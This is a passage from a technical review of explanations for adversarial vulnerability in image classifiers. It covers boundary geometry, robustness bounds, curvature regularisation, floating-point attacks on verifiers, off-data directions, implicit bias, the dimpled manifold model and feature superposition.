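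A network could have memorised the wrong labels without failing under perturbations of size 0.01. It could place a round dip with a radius of 4 around each mislabelled image, with no other image inside. A test image outside the dip would have to move at least 2 units into it before its class changed. Storing the centres of 1,000 dips takes about 3.1 million numbers, fewer than the roughly 11 million parameters in a ResNet18. Separate dips of this kind therefore cannot explain why the trained network failed on almost every test image.

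A flat boundary through the white images fits the result better. Such a boundary can almost always separate randomly labelled points if there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. The dataset has about 5,000 white images in 3,072 dimensions, so one flat boundary could separate the mislabelled white images from the rest using only the pixel noise. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.058 along any single direction. A perturbation of 0.01 per pixel, with signs that match the boundary's weights, typically moves an image by 0.44 perpendicular to the boundary, almost eight times that standard deviation. It could therefore push nearly every white image across the boundary.

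If the network did something like this, it needed nonlinearity mainly to make different cuts through the white and the black images. Each test image would then be vulnerable for the same reason as in a linear classifier with badly chosen weights. The failure at 0.01 shows that the effect of the wrong labels spread far beyond the mislabelled images, although it does not prove that the cuts were flat.

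### Looking for pockets around photographs

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, tested the pockets conjecture on trained networks. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the later perturbations should be much longer, and directions between the ones found should often miss the pocket.

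With an ordinary ResNet-50, perturbations of L2 length 0.25 reduced accuracy to 1.91% along the nearest direction and to 10.48% along the tenth. At a length of 0.5, accuracy was 0% along each of the first ten. The researchers also sampled 100 random mixtures of these directions for each image. As they included more directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, though it was much larger for occasional mixtures. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated.

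The measured distances include only boundary points with valid pixel values, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled mixtures for the ordinary network. Fifty directions are also a small fraction of 3,072. A search for the nearest boundary can miss pockets farther away, including bugs like the one Crawford and colleagues plotted in a narrow dip. Still, the results show that the errors closest to an ordinary image usually belong to a broad region, which the pockets conjecture did not predict.

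### How steep a network must be to fit noisy labels

The slope of 2/r applies to one wrong label with close neighbours. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general bound for models that fit many noisy labels. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

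up to logarithmic factors. The bound has three conditions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over the data.
- The labels contain some noise that the input cannot predict, with average variance σ², and the model's mean squared error on the training set is at least ϵ below σ².

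For a function with Lipschitz constant L, isoperimetry requires

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right),$$

where c is a constant of the distribution. With c = L = 1 and d = 3,072, the function's output differs from its average by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in two million. Such a function cannot give 1 for half the images and −1 for the other half. High-dimensional Gaussian data satisfy the condition, as do points spread evenly over a sphere.

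In outline, the proof shows that a gentle function is very unlikely to match random labels.

1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. By isoperimetry, it can output at least one of the two labels only with a probability of about exp(−d/L²) or less.
2. If both labels are common, its chance of matching all n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. With N candidate functions, the chance that at least one of them matches is at most N times as large.
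4. A family with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite set whose size N has a logarithm of about p. The chance is therefore about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least √(nd/p).

For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a network with 10 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 3.9. Reducing it to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, as in Nakkiran's dataset, the best rule has a mean squared error of 0.36, so σ, the square root of that error, is 0.6. A model that memorises every label has ϵ = 0.36, so ϵ/σ is 0.6.

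The value 3.9 shows how the bound scales but is not a guaranteed minimum. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit but unoptimised constants. It multiplies √(nd/p) by ϵ/512 and divides the result by the square root of a logarithmic term. For the memorised labels, the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant is then less than 0.003, which is too small to be useful.

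Even a slope of 3.9 would not explain the usual adversarial examples. Bubeck and Sellke scale the data to a diameter of about 1, so a score with this slope falls from 1 to 0 over about a quarter of the diameter. The standard perturbation of 8/255 is only about 6% of the length of an image. The Lipschitz constant is the largest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so its steep parts could lie where there are almost no images. Peter describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues that is closer to what an attacker needs, because it limits the average distance to the decision boundary for classifiers that fit their training data.

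Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions, but Bubeck and Sellke hope the bound still holds with a smaller effective dimension. In a comparison they call highly speculative, they assume 15 to 150 effective dimensions for handwritten digits and predict that a robust model needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10⁶. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that, without isoperimetry, a number of parameters proportional to n rather than nd may be enough for a smooth fit.

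The bound also applies only to models that fit noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that training can avoid the bound by stopping once the error reaches the noise level, which is how early stopping helped with the black and white images. They prove their main result for squared error and extend it to other losses that change at a limited rate. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended such bounds to common classification losses.

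### Curvature close to an image

A network can be fragile near an image even if its gradient there is small, because the gradient may grow along the way. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, analysed this by approximating the loss near an image with a quadratic function. Let c be the increase in loss that changes the answer, g the input gradient and ν the largest curvature, which they assume is not negative. If the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the shortest perturbation that changes the answer has an L2 length of

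$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the perturbation length is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.2 when ν = 40. If the gradient is zero, no perturbation works under a linear estimate, but the quadratic approximation gives a length of √(2c/ν), or 0.71 for ν = 4. A linear model cannot have this weakness, because if its gradient is zero, its output is constant everywhere.

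If the two directions differ, the formula gives a lower limit, and a similar formula gives an upper limit. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

Their attacks also show that the gradient of an ordinary network changes within a small perturbation. With ε = 4/255, a ResNet-18 still classified 38.0% of images correctly under the one-step FGSM attack but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. If the network had been nearly linear over that distance, one step would have worked almost as well as 20. After the team fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, it classified 61.0% correctly under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, and the curvature of the loss had fallen sharply.

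Lower curvature could have been a side effect of that training, so they tried to reduce it directly. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds a penalty to the loss during 20 passes of fine-tuning:

1. Compute the input gradient at a training image.
2. Take a short step along the signs of this gradient and compute the gradient again.
3. Add to the loss a multiple of the squared length of the difference between the two gradients.

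The step has to cover a finite distance because the gradient of a ReLU network's class scores changes only where linear regions meet.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD at 8/255 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD at 8/255 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

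CURE achieved most of the gain from adversarial training without computing the loss on perturbed images. A gradient-free attack left the larger network with 44.5% accuracy, more than PGD did, so the team found no sign of obfuscated gradients. However, these are the developers' own tests, and stronger standard attacks appeared later. During fine-tuning, the team tracked curvature and accuracy under attack but not the size of the gradient. The penalty may have reduced the gradient too, and according to the formula, a smaller gradient would also make the network more robust.

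The result is compatible with the claim that networks are too linear, although it is presented as the opposite. A steep linear function is vulnerable without any curvature.

More recently, Paiton and colleagues computed the curvature of the decision boundary itself, using smooth activations so that second derivatives exist. They also found that boundaries were flatter after adversarial training, and that the training method mattered more than the architecture. In ordinary networks, the boundary near an image bowed away from it on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sharp protrusions towards the image caused most adversarial examples.

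It is less clear which changes to training reduce vulnerability by reducing curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent networks from overfitting to the adversarial examples they train on. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that too little curvature also hurts, and that results are best when an activation's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10. But the paper explains this through the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which may differ from the curvature with respect to the pixels.

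*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links large learning rates to lower input curvature, but it studies the stability of attributions (scores for how much each pixel contributed to an answer), not of the answers. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) reports flatter behaviour around inputs than SAM produces, at similar accuracy, on handwritten digits and a small artificial dataset.

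Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained networks one layer at a time so that images of the same class had similar internal responses. These networks had smoother representations and lost accuracy more slowly under attack than networks with standard training. But the main tests used only FGSM and random noise on small networks. In the CURE experiments, FGSM made an ordinary network look far more robust than it was, so the result needs to be repeated with PGD.

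### How nonlinearity can protect a network

Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that only a nonlinear model can be constant around each training point and still give different answers at different points. Bubeck and Sellke use this ability to show that their bound is close to the best possible. For points spread over a high-dimensional sphere with radius 1, any two are almost certainly at least 1 apart, provided that n is not exponentially large. One can then fit every label with a sum of smooth bumps,

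$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, g(\|x-x_i\|),$$

where g falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. The slope stays moderate however many labels are wrong. These are the same kind of bumps as the three-ReLU dip, but they are wide because the neighbours are far away. The construction needs n(d + 1) parameters to store the images and labels, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10. That matches the size at which √(nd/p) falls to 1.

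A simple comparison shows how much room nonlinearity can create. Take 1,000 random points on this sphere in 3,072 dimensions, half of them labelled 1 and half −1 at random. Suppose that a flat boundary with unit weight vector w keeps every point at least a distance m away on the correct side. Adding up the 1,000 conditions gives

$$1000\,m\;\le\; w\cdot\sum_i y_i x_i\;\le\;\Big\|\sum_i y_i x_i\Big\|\;\approx\;\sqrt{1000},$$

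so m can be at most about 0.032. A rule that assigns each input the label of its nearest training point has a highly nonlinear boundary. Since the points are about 1.41 apart, this boundary stays about 0.7 away from each of them, more than 20 times as far.

The labels in this example are random, whereas real classes have patterns that a flat boundary can use. Protecting the training points also does not guarantee correct answers on new images, and Bubeck and Sellke say that how smooth fitting relates to robust accuracy on new data is an open problem. Still, the comparison shows that nonlinearity does not have to make a model fragile, and that on some datasets a model must be nonlinear to be robust.

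### Errors in the arithmetic

Rounding is difficult to account for in any explanation based on the learned function. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. In the common single-precision format, adding 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives exactly 1, and adding it again still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 2⁻²³, which is large enough that adding it to 1 gives a number larger than 1. The order of the additions can therefore change a network's score, and different programs add in different orders.

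In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating point error to defeat a verifier, a program meant to prove that no perturbation within a bound changes a network's answer. Their attack had three steps and targeted networks trained on PGD examples of digits and CIFAR-10 images.

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just confirms that the network is robust around it. Darkening it by another ten-millionth or less would make the verifier report an adversarial example.
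2. Use the verifier to find the perturbed image, within the allowed bound, whose score comes closest to changing the answer.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this image, keep those that lower the score and stop when the running program misclassifies the image.

The resulting image lies within the bound, and the program misclassifies it, although the verifier has certified that no such image exists. Each way of computing the network's convolutions has its own rounding errors, so the attacker must repeat the last step for each. If attackers can also supply the network, they can choose weights whose rounding errors cause a faster, approximate verifier to give wrong results. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier has to account for rounding to give any guarantee against an attacker. As an alternative, they suggest networks with quantised (coarsely stepped) numbers,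 which avoid floating-point error.

In one experiment, changing one pixel value by at most a millionth made the network's output fluctuate irregularly, although no ReLU unit switched on or off. In exact arithmetic, the output would have followed a straight line over that range. The fluctuation therefore came from rounding rather than the network's own nonlinearity, and a linear classifier computed with rounded sums can have it too.

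Most of the perturbation in this attack is of the ordinary kind and brings the score almost to zero. Rounding supplies only the last tiny change. Where the exact score is smaller than the rounding error, the predicted class can switch back and forth between neighbouring inputs, much as in Tanay and Griffin's classifier. But this happens only in a thin layer along the boundary. If rounding changes the score by 10⁻⁶ and the slope is 1, the layer extends 10⁻⁶ to either side, which is much too thin to explain why ordinary photographs have adversarial examples.

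## Directions in which the training data do not vary

Photographs occupy a small part of pixel space. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whereas random pixel values look like static. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) measures this with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. For handwritten digits, the figures are 86 and 153 out of 784.

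The training loss depends only on a model's outputs at the training images. An off-data direction is one along which those images do not vary. Two models that differ only in how they respond to changes along such a direction have the same loss, so fitting the data does not favour the less sensitive one.

### Tilting a flat boundary

Tanay and Griffin showed that even a linear classifier can be vulnerable in this way. Suppose inputs have two independent Gaussian coordinates, x with variance 1 and z with a much smaller variance v, and the classifier's weights are (cos θ, sin θ). At θ = 0 it uses only x. As θ approaches 90°, the boundary tilts until it lies almost flat along the x axis, close to the data. Tilting it from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the predicted class for a share

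$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan\!\big(\sqrt{v}\,\tan\theta_2\big)-\arctan\!\big(\sqrt{v}\,\tan\theta_1\big)\Big]$$

of the inputs. In their example, v is 10⁻⁶ and the boundary tilts from 9° to 81°, which changes only 0.2% of the predictions. The distance from the input (1, 0) to the boundary is cos θ, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.16. Tilting further, to 89.1°, would change 2% of the predictions and reduce the distance to 0.016. If v is zero, no tilt short of 90° changes any prediction on the data, however close the boundary comes.

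Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary lies close to the data, and that this matters more than linearity or a large number of pixels. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the L2 perturbation that fooled a linear classifier on 99% of digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, and was as visible as before. They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier gave nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right, so changing its answer required visibly repainting that half.

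Training tilts the boundary when tilting it helps fit the training set. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, whose labels no rule can predict. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. When it had to fit every training image, its weights pointed 87° away from the line joining the two class averages, and faint, noise-like perturbations fooled it. The angle was only 3° when it could misclassify some training images.

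In a test with 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty on large weights raised this angle from about 4° to 83°. The extra tilt was mostly along directions of low variance and never along directions of zero variance. A support vector machine keeps its weight vector as short as possible, and a component along a zero-variance direction would add length without separating any examples. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable in these directions only if its training method leaves such a component in place.

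### Weights that keep their starting values

Gradient descent from random weights is such a method. Melamed and colleagues study the two-layer network

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\,\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x),$$

where x has d dimensions. It starts as the random ReLU network that Bubeck and colleagues studied, with Gaussian entries of variance 1/d in each w_i and random output weights u_i of ±1/√m. Training changes only the w_i. All training inputs lie in a linear subspace P, the equivalent of a line or plane through the origin, which leaves ℓ off-data dimensions. The vulnerability then follows in five steps.

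1. For a training input x_j, the derivative of the loss with respect to w_i is a multiple of x_j if unit i is active, and zero otherwise.
2. Every update therefore adds a combination of training inputs to w_i, and any such combination lies in P.
3. The part of w_i perpendicular to P, written r_i here, keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.
4. For an input in P, r_i · x is zero, so r_i has no effect on the training loss.
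5. The input gradient still contains r_i. Its part perpendicular to P is the sum of u_i r_i over the active units.

Each r_i has a squared length of about ℓ/d. If k units are active, their random signs make the length of the sum about √(kℓ/md). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), it is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}.$$

If handwritten digits lay exactly in 32 dimensions, ℓ, the number of directions in which the data do not vary, would be 752. With half the units active, the gradient in those directions would have a length of about 0.69, and the theorem would guarantee at least 0.49. An untrained network's gradient has a length of about 0.71, so training would remove little of that sensitivity. If the trained network's output were 2 and the gradient stayed constant, an off-data step of length 2.9 would bring the output to zero. That step is about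 a tenth of the length of an input whose entries have magnitude around 1.

The argument doesn't depend on ReLU, because a linear classifier trained from random weights also keeps its off-data component. But ReLU makes it harder to prove that a perturbation works, since units can switch on or off as the input moves. A second theorem avoids this problem by replacing the gradient with a sum of the r_i over all units, active or not, with signs that depend on u_i. Moving in this direction raises the inputs to units that count against the current answer and does not raise the inputs to the others. The same direction works for every input in P, though the required distance varies.

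The second theorem needs ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). For CIFAR-10 images, where d = 3,072, this allows at most eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are active and count against the answer, the guaranteed length is also about 45 times the output. The input has a length of only about 55, so the rough estimate is more informative than the proof for images of this size.

Perturbations along directions in which the training data do not vary are adversarial bugs, because such directions cannot predict a label. These perturbations should also fail to transfer between networks, like those of untrained networks, because they depend on random starting weights.

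### Two remedies and a limit

The analysis suggests two ways to shrink r_i. One is to start with smaller weights. Reducing their initial standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits the off-data gradient to 1/√d, with high probability. For d = 784, this makes the initial weights about 40 times smaller. The other is L2 regularisation, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With step size η, each update multiplies r_i by 1 − ηλ, and no training example increases it again. If ηλ is 10⁻⁴, r_i shrinks by a factor of 40 in about 37,000 steps.

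Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network on two datasets. One contained random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and the other contained digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They measured how far PGD had to move each of 200 points per dataset to change the network's answer. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased this distance for off-data and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data's subspace. In small two- and three-dimensional examples, both remedies moved the decision boundary away from the data.

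The digits satisfied the theorem's assumption because the researchers had projected them. Unprojected photographs vary at least slightly in most directions. In CIFAR-10, the 2,856 directions outside the top 216 together account for 5% of the variance, so their average variance is about 1/250 of the average in the top group. In linear regression, gradient descent corrects a weight at a rate proportional to the variance along its direction. If networks behave similarly, training changes the weights along these low-variance directions only slowly, and much of their random starting value may remain when training stops.

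The effect of L2 regularisation also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every principal component had the same variance, then chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. The classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its output. The rescaling had greatly enlarged the components with almost no variance, including some whose apparent variance came only from numerical error.

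### Implicit bias

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and the training method determines which one the network reaches. Researchers call the tendency towards particular solutions implicit bias, because no term in the loss asks for them. For two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), earlier work had shown that if gradient flow fits all the data, the direction of the weight vector θ converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for

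$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every } i.$$

Training tends towards small weights that still give every example a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. For a linear classifier, this puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that in a neural network, the same tendency can put the boundary close to the examples instead.

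Their simplest example has d training inputs in d dimensions. Input x_i has the value √d in position i and zeros elsewhere, and half the inputs belong to each class. Two networks fit these data, each with one unit per example:

- The robust network uses units max(0, 2x_j·x/d − 1). At each training input, one unit is active, and the constant −1 keeps the others well below zero. Changing the answer takes a perturbation of at least √d/2, or 27.7 for d = 3,072.
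- The fragile network uses units max(0, x_j·x/d). At each training input, all the other units receive exactly zero, so a slight push switches them on. Adding 4/√d to every position that belongs to the other class changes the score from 1 to −1, with a perturbation of length 2.83 in any dimension.

The sum of the fragile network's squared weights is about half that of the robust network's, so it is the better solution to the minimisation problem. It fails because d/2 units each add a small amount to the same sum, much as thousands of pixels do in a linear classifier.

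The general theorem covers training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A robust network exists for these inputs, but any network that satisfies the first-order conditions fails under a perturbation in the direction Σyᵢxᵢ, the sum of the training inputs with signs given by their labels. For m examples in balanced classes, the perturbation's length is of order √(d/m). The theorem holds for up to about d/3 examples if they are exactly perpendicular, but only up to about √d if they are random.

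Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random examples, where d, the number of input dimensions, ranged from 100 to 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the network's classification of every example whose score was close to the smallest, which included at least 92% of the examples. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. These failures were all on training examples, and the team leaves test data to later work.

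This perturbation is a combination of training inputs, so it is not an off-data perturbation. As training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without bound and their random starting values become negligible, so smaller initial weights cannot remove the weakness. The perturbation's direction depends only on the training data, so it transfers to every two-layer network that gradient flow produces from that dataset.

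The labels in the experiments were random, so no pattern could predict the labels of new inputs. These perturbations are therefore adversarial bugs that networks trained on the same data share. They would wrongly count as data patterns under the score that Crawford and colleagues use.

### A different activation changes the outcome

Frei and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to clustered data. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) summarises their finding that when the clusters are nearly perpendicular to one another, gradient flow trains a two-layer ReLU network that classifies new data accurately but fails under small perturbations, although a much more robust ReLU network exists.

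Min and Vidal's own version has K clusters, divided between two classes, with perpendicular centres of length 1. They compare two classifiers:

- An averaging classifier has one ReLU unit per class, pointing towards the average of that class's cluster centres. It fails under perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K.
- A cluster-by-cluster classifier has a unit for every centre and raises each unit's output to a power p of at least 2. It withstands perturbations up to about √2/2, or 0.71, however many clusters there are.

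With ten clusters, six of them in the positive class, an input at a positive centre has a coordinate of 1 along that centre and 0 along the other nine. An attacker lowers the six positive coordinates by 0.1 each and raises the four negative ones by 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.32. The averaging classifier adds up the coordinates of each class before applying the ReLU, so it gets 0.4 for both classes and its score falls from 1 to 0. The cluster-by-cluster classifier raises each cluster's output to the power p, which makes the small contributions almost vanish. With p = 3, its score is still 0.9³ − 4 × 0.1³ = 0.725.

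Min and Vidal add a power, p, to the network's activation function. For an input of length 1, their polynomial ReLU multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. Early in training, each unit's weights turn towards a weighted sum of the inputs that activate it. With p = 1, these inputs count equally, so units in the same class move towards the class average. With p = 3, inputs at smaller angles to the unit's weights count more, so units tend to align with individual clusters.

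Min and Vidal prove part of this for the early phase of training on the exact cluster centres. They conjecture that training ends at the two classifiers, and their simulations support this. In a test with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, ordinary ReLU units learned the class averages, while polynomial ones learned the separate centres. The initial weights had a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁷, so large initial weights didn't cause the ReLU network's vulnerability. Networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even also became more robust as p increased, and slightly more accurate on clean images.

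Whether training leads to a fragile solution here depends on whether the activation lets many weak responses add up, as a linear model does. Nonlinearity alone doesn't determine this, because both networks are nonlinear.

### The dimpled manifold model

A manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space, describes photographs more closely than a linear subspace does. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface and then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image is on the correct side. On this account, training is easier when the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the surface, because shallow dimples are enough, but the steep slope also means that inputs a short distance off the surface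 are misclassified.

Their clearest demonstration uses a flat sheet of points in a three-dimensional cube, with clusters of two classes arranged like a chessboard. The trained boundary lay almost parallel to the sheet, passing just above one class and just below the other, although a vertical boundary between the clusters would have been robust. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases, but the distance was already small before training.

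To test real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. They compared the length of PGD perturbations with the length of their component along the manifold. They also restricted PGD to moving only on or only off the manifold. The last two columns give the distance each restricted attack needed as a percentage of the distance for unrestricted PGD.

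| Images | Manifold dimensions | Total length ÷ on-manifold length, random vector | Total length ÷ on-manifold length, PGD | On-manifold attack | Off-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.68 | 364% | 103% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 623% | 101% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 570% | 102% |

Shamir and colleagues conclude that networks mainly use off-manifold directions. But a random vector is also nearly perpendicular to a manifold with so few dimensions. The perturbations were less perpendicular than a random vector on digits and ImageNet, and only slightly more so on CIFAR-10. If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, on-manifold attacks would need about 700%, 490% and 650% of the unrestricted distance, which is not far from the measured values for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The results show that training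 does not remove off-manifold sensitivity, but they do not show that training makes the slope especially steep in those directions.

The approximation of the manifold is also coarse. The CIFAR-10 reconstructions were an average distance of 7.88 from the original images, about 26 times the length of a typical perturbation. The restricted attacks clipped pixel values to the valid range after choosing an on- or off-manifold step, which can change the step's direction. Paiton and colleagues found this problem in Tramèr and colleagues' earlier count of adversarial directions. In the 100 images they checked, no two of the supposedly perpendicular directions were still exactly perpendicular after clipping.

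Shamir and colleagues use the model to give another explanation of the relabelling experiment, in which a new network learned to classify clean images from perturbed images with wrong labels. They suggest that the perturbations shift the whole surface, and that the new network's boundary follows it and ends up close to the old one. But the new boundary need not end up there. For example, a linear classifier could have one weight for the visible object and one for the perturbation, and be trained on cats with a dog perturbation and the label "dog", and on dogs with a cat perturbation and the label "cat". The shortest weight vector that fits these images uses both cues, so the classifier would call a clean cat a dog.

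Shamir and colleagues present their model as compatible with the explanation based on non-robust features. They regard the transfer of adversarial examples between different networks as the model's main open problem and hope the shared shape of the manifold will help explain it.

### Perturbations within the data's own variation

Some adversarial examples may stay on the manifold, meaning that the perturbed image could have appeared in the dataset. According to Shamir and colleagues, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold and argued that those on it are generalisation errors, the mistakes that a test set measures. If so, better accuracy on new images should make on-manifold examples rarer but need not affect those just off the manifold.

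In the attacks by Shamir and colleagues, on-manifold perturbations made visible changes towards the target class, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2 or reshaping an aeroplane's wings like a bird's. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations needed an average L2 length of 1.87, compared with about 0.3 for unrestricted PGD. Some of the perturbed images may no longer belong to their original class, in which case they are not adversarial examples.

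A perturbation can move an input off the data manifold using only directions in which the data vary. In Min and Vidal's example, the data vary along all ten cluster centres, but an input that combines small amounts of all ten belongs to no cluster.

If the new network in the relabelling experiment learned patterns that predict the labels of clean images, those patterns must vary across the data, so strictly off-data perturbations cannot explain the experiment either. The variation can be very small, though, and by Goh's formula a linear feature that varies very little is fragile.

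Low-variance directions can therefore produce both non-robust features and bugs, and Tanay and Griffin's classification separates the two. Some tilting of the boundary improves accuracy on new data but also creates adversarial examples. Further tilting fits only chance patterns in the training set. Their digit classifier went through both stages as they weakened the penalty on large weights, with test error first falling and then rising. They suspected that adversarial examples in deep networks come mainly from the further tilting, but the relabelling results suggest that the tilting that improves accuracy matters too.

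More recent work finds that a few directions can account for much of a network's vulnerability. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), removing a seven-dimensional subspace from perturbations of 784-dimensional inputs eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. This result fits either explanation, because the seven directions could lie within the data's main variation or outside it. Measuring how much the data vary along them, and whether that variation predicts the label, would help distinguish the two explanations.

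## Interference between features that share dimensions

The cluster centres in Min and Vidal's example are perpendicular, which requires at least one dimension per cluster. Many layers have too few dimensions for this. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet from a layer with 512 dimensions, so the directions it uses for the classes cannot all be perpendicular. The idea that this shortage of dimensions might make networks vulnerable goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

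### Storing more features than dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, that a layer represents as a direction. If feature i has the direction vᵢ, with length 1, and the activation aᵢ, the layer's output h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

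The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is interference, the effect of other active features whose directions are not perpendicular to vⱼ. Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions from which a later layer can still approximately recover each feature.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were equally important and each was active on 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. Each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If only feature 1 is active, with an activation of 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31.

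A ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, and a negative bias can remove the other two errors. Multiplying every readout by 1.45 and subtracting 0.45 before the ReLU gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. This correction also shrinks weaker activations, so an activation of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. The trained networks used a milder version, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

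The correction works because the data are sparse. If each of the five features is active independently on 5% of inputs, 97.7% of inputs have at most one active feature. A linear decoder cannot filter this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that for two sparse features in one dimension, a ReLU decoder can recover almost all the variance, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained. A linear network trained to reconstruct its inputs therefore never uses superposition. It stores as many features as it has dimensions and ignores the others.

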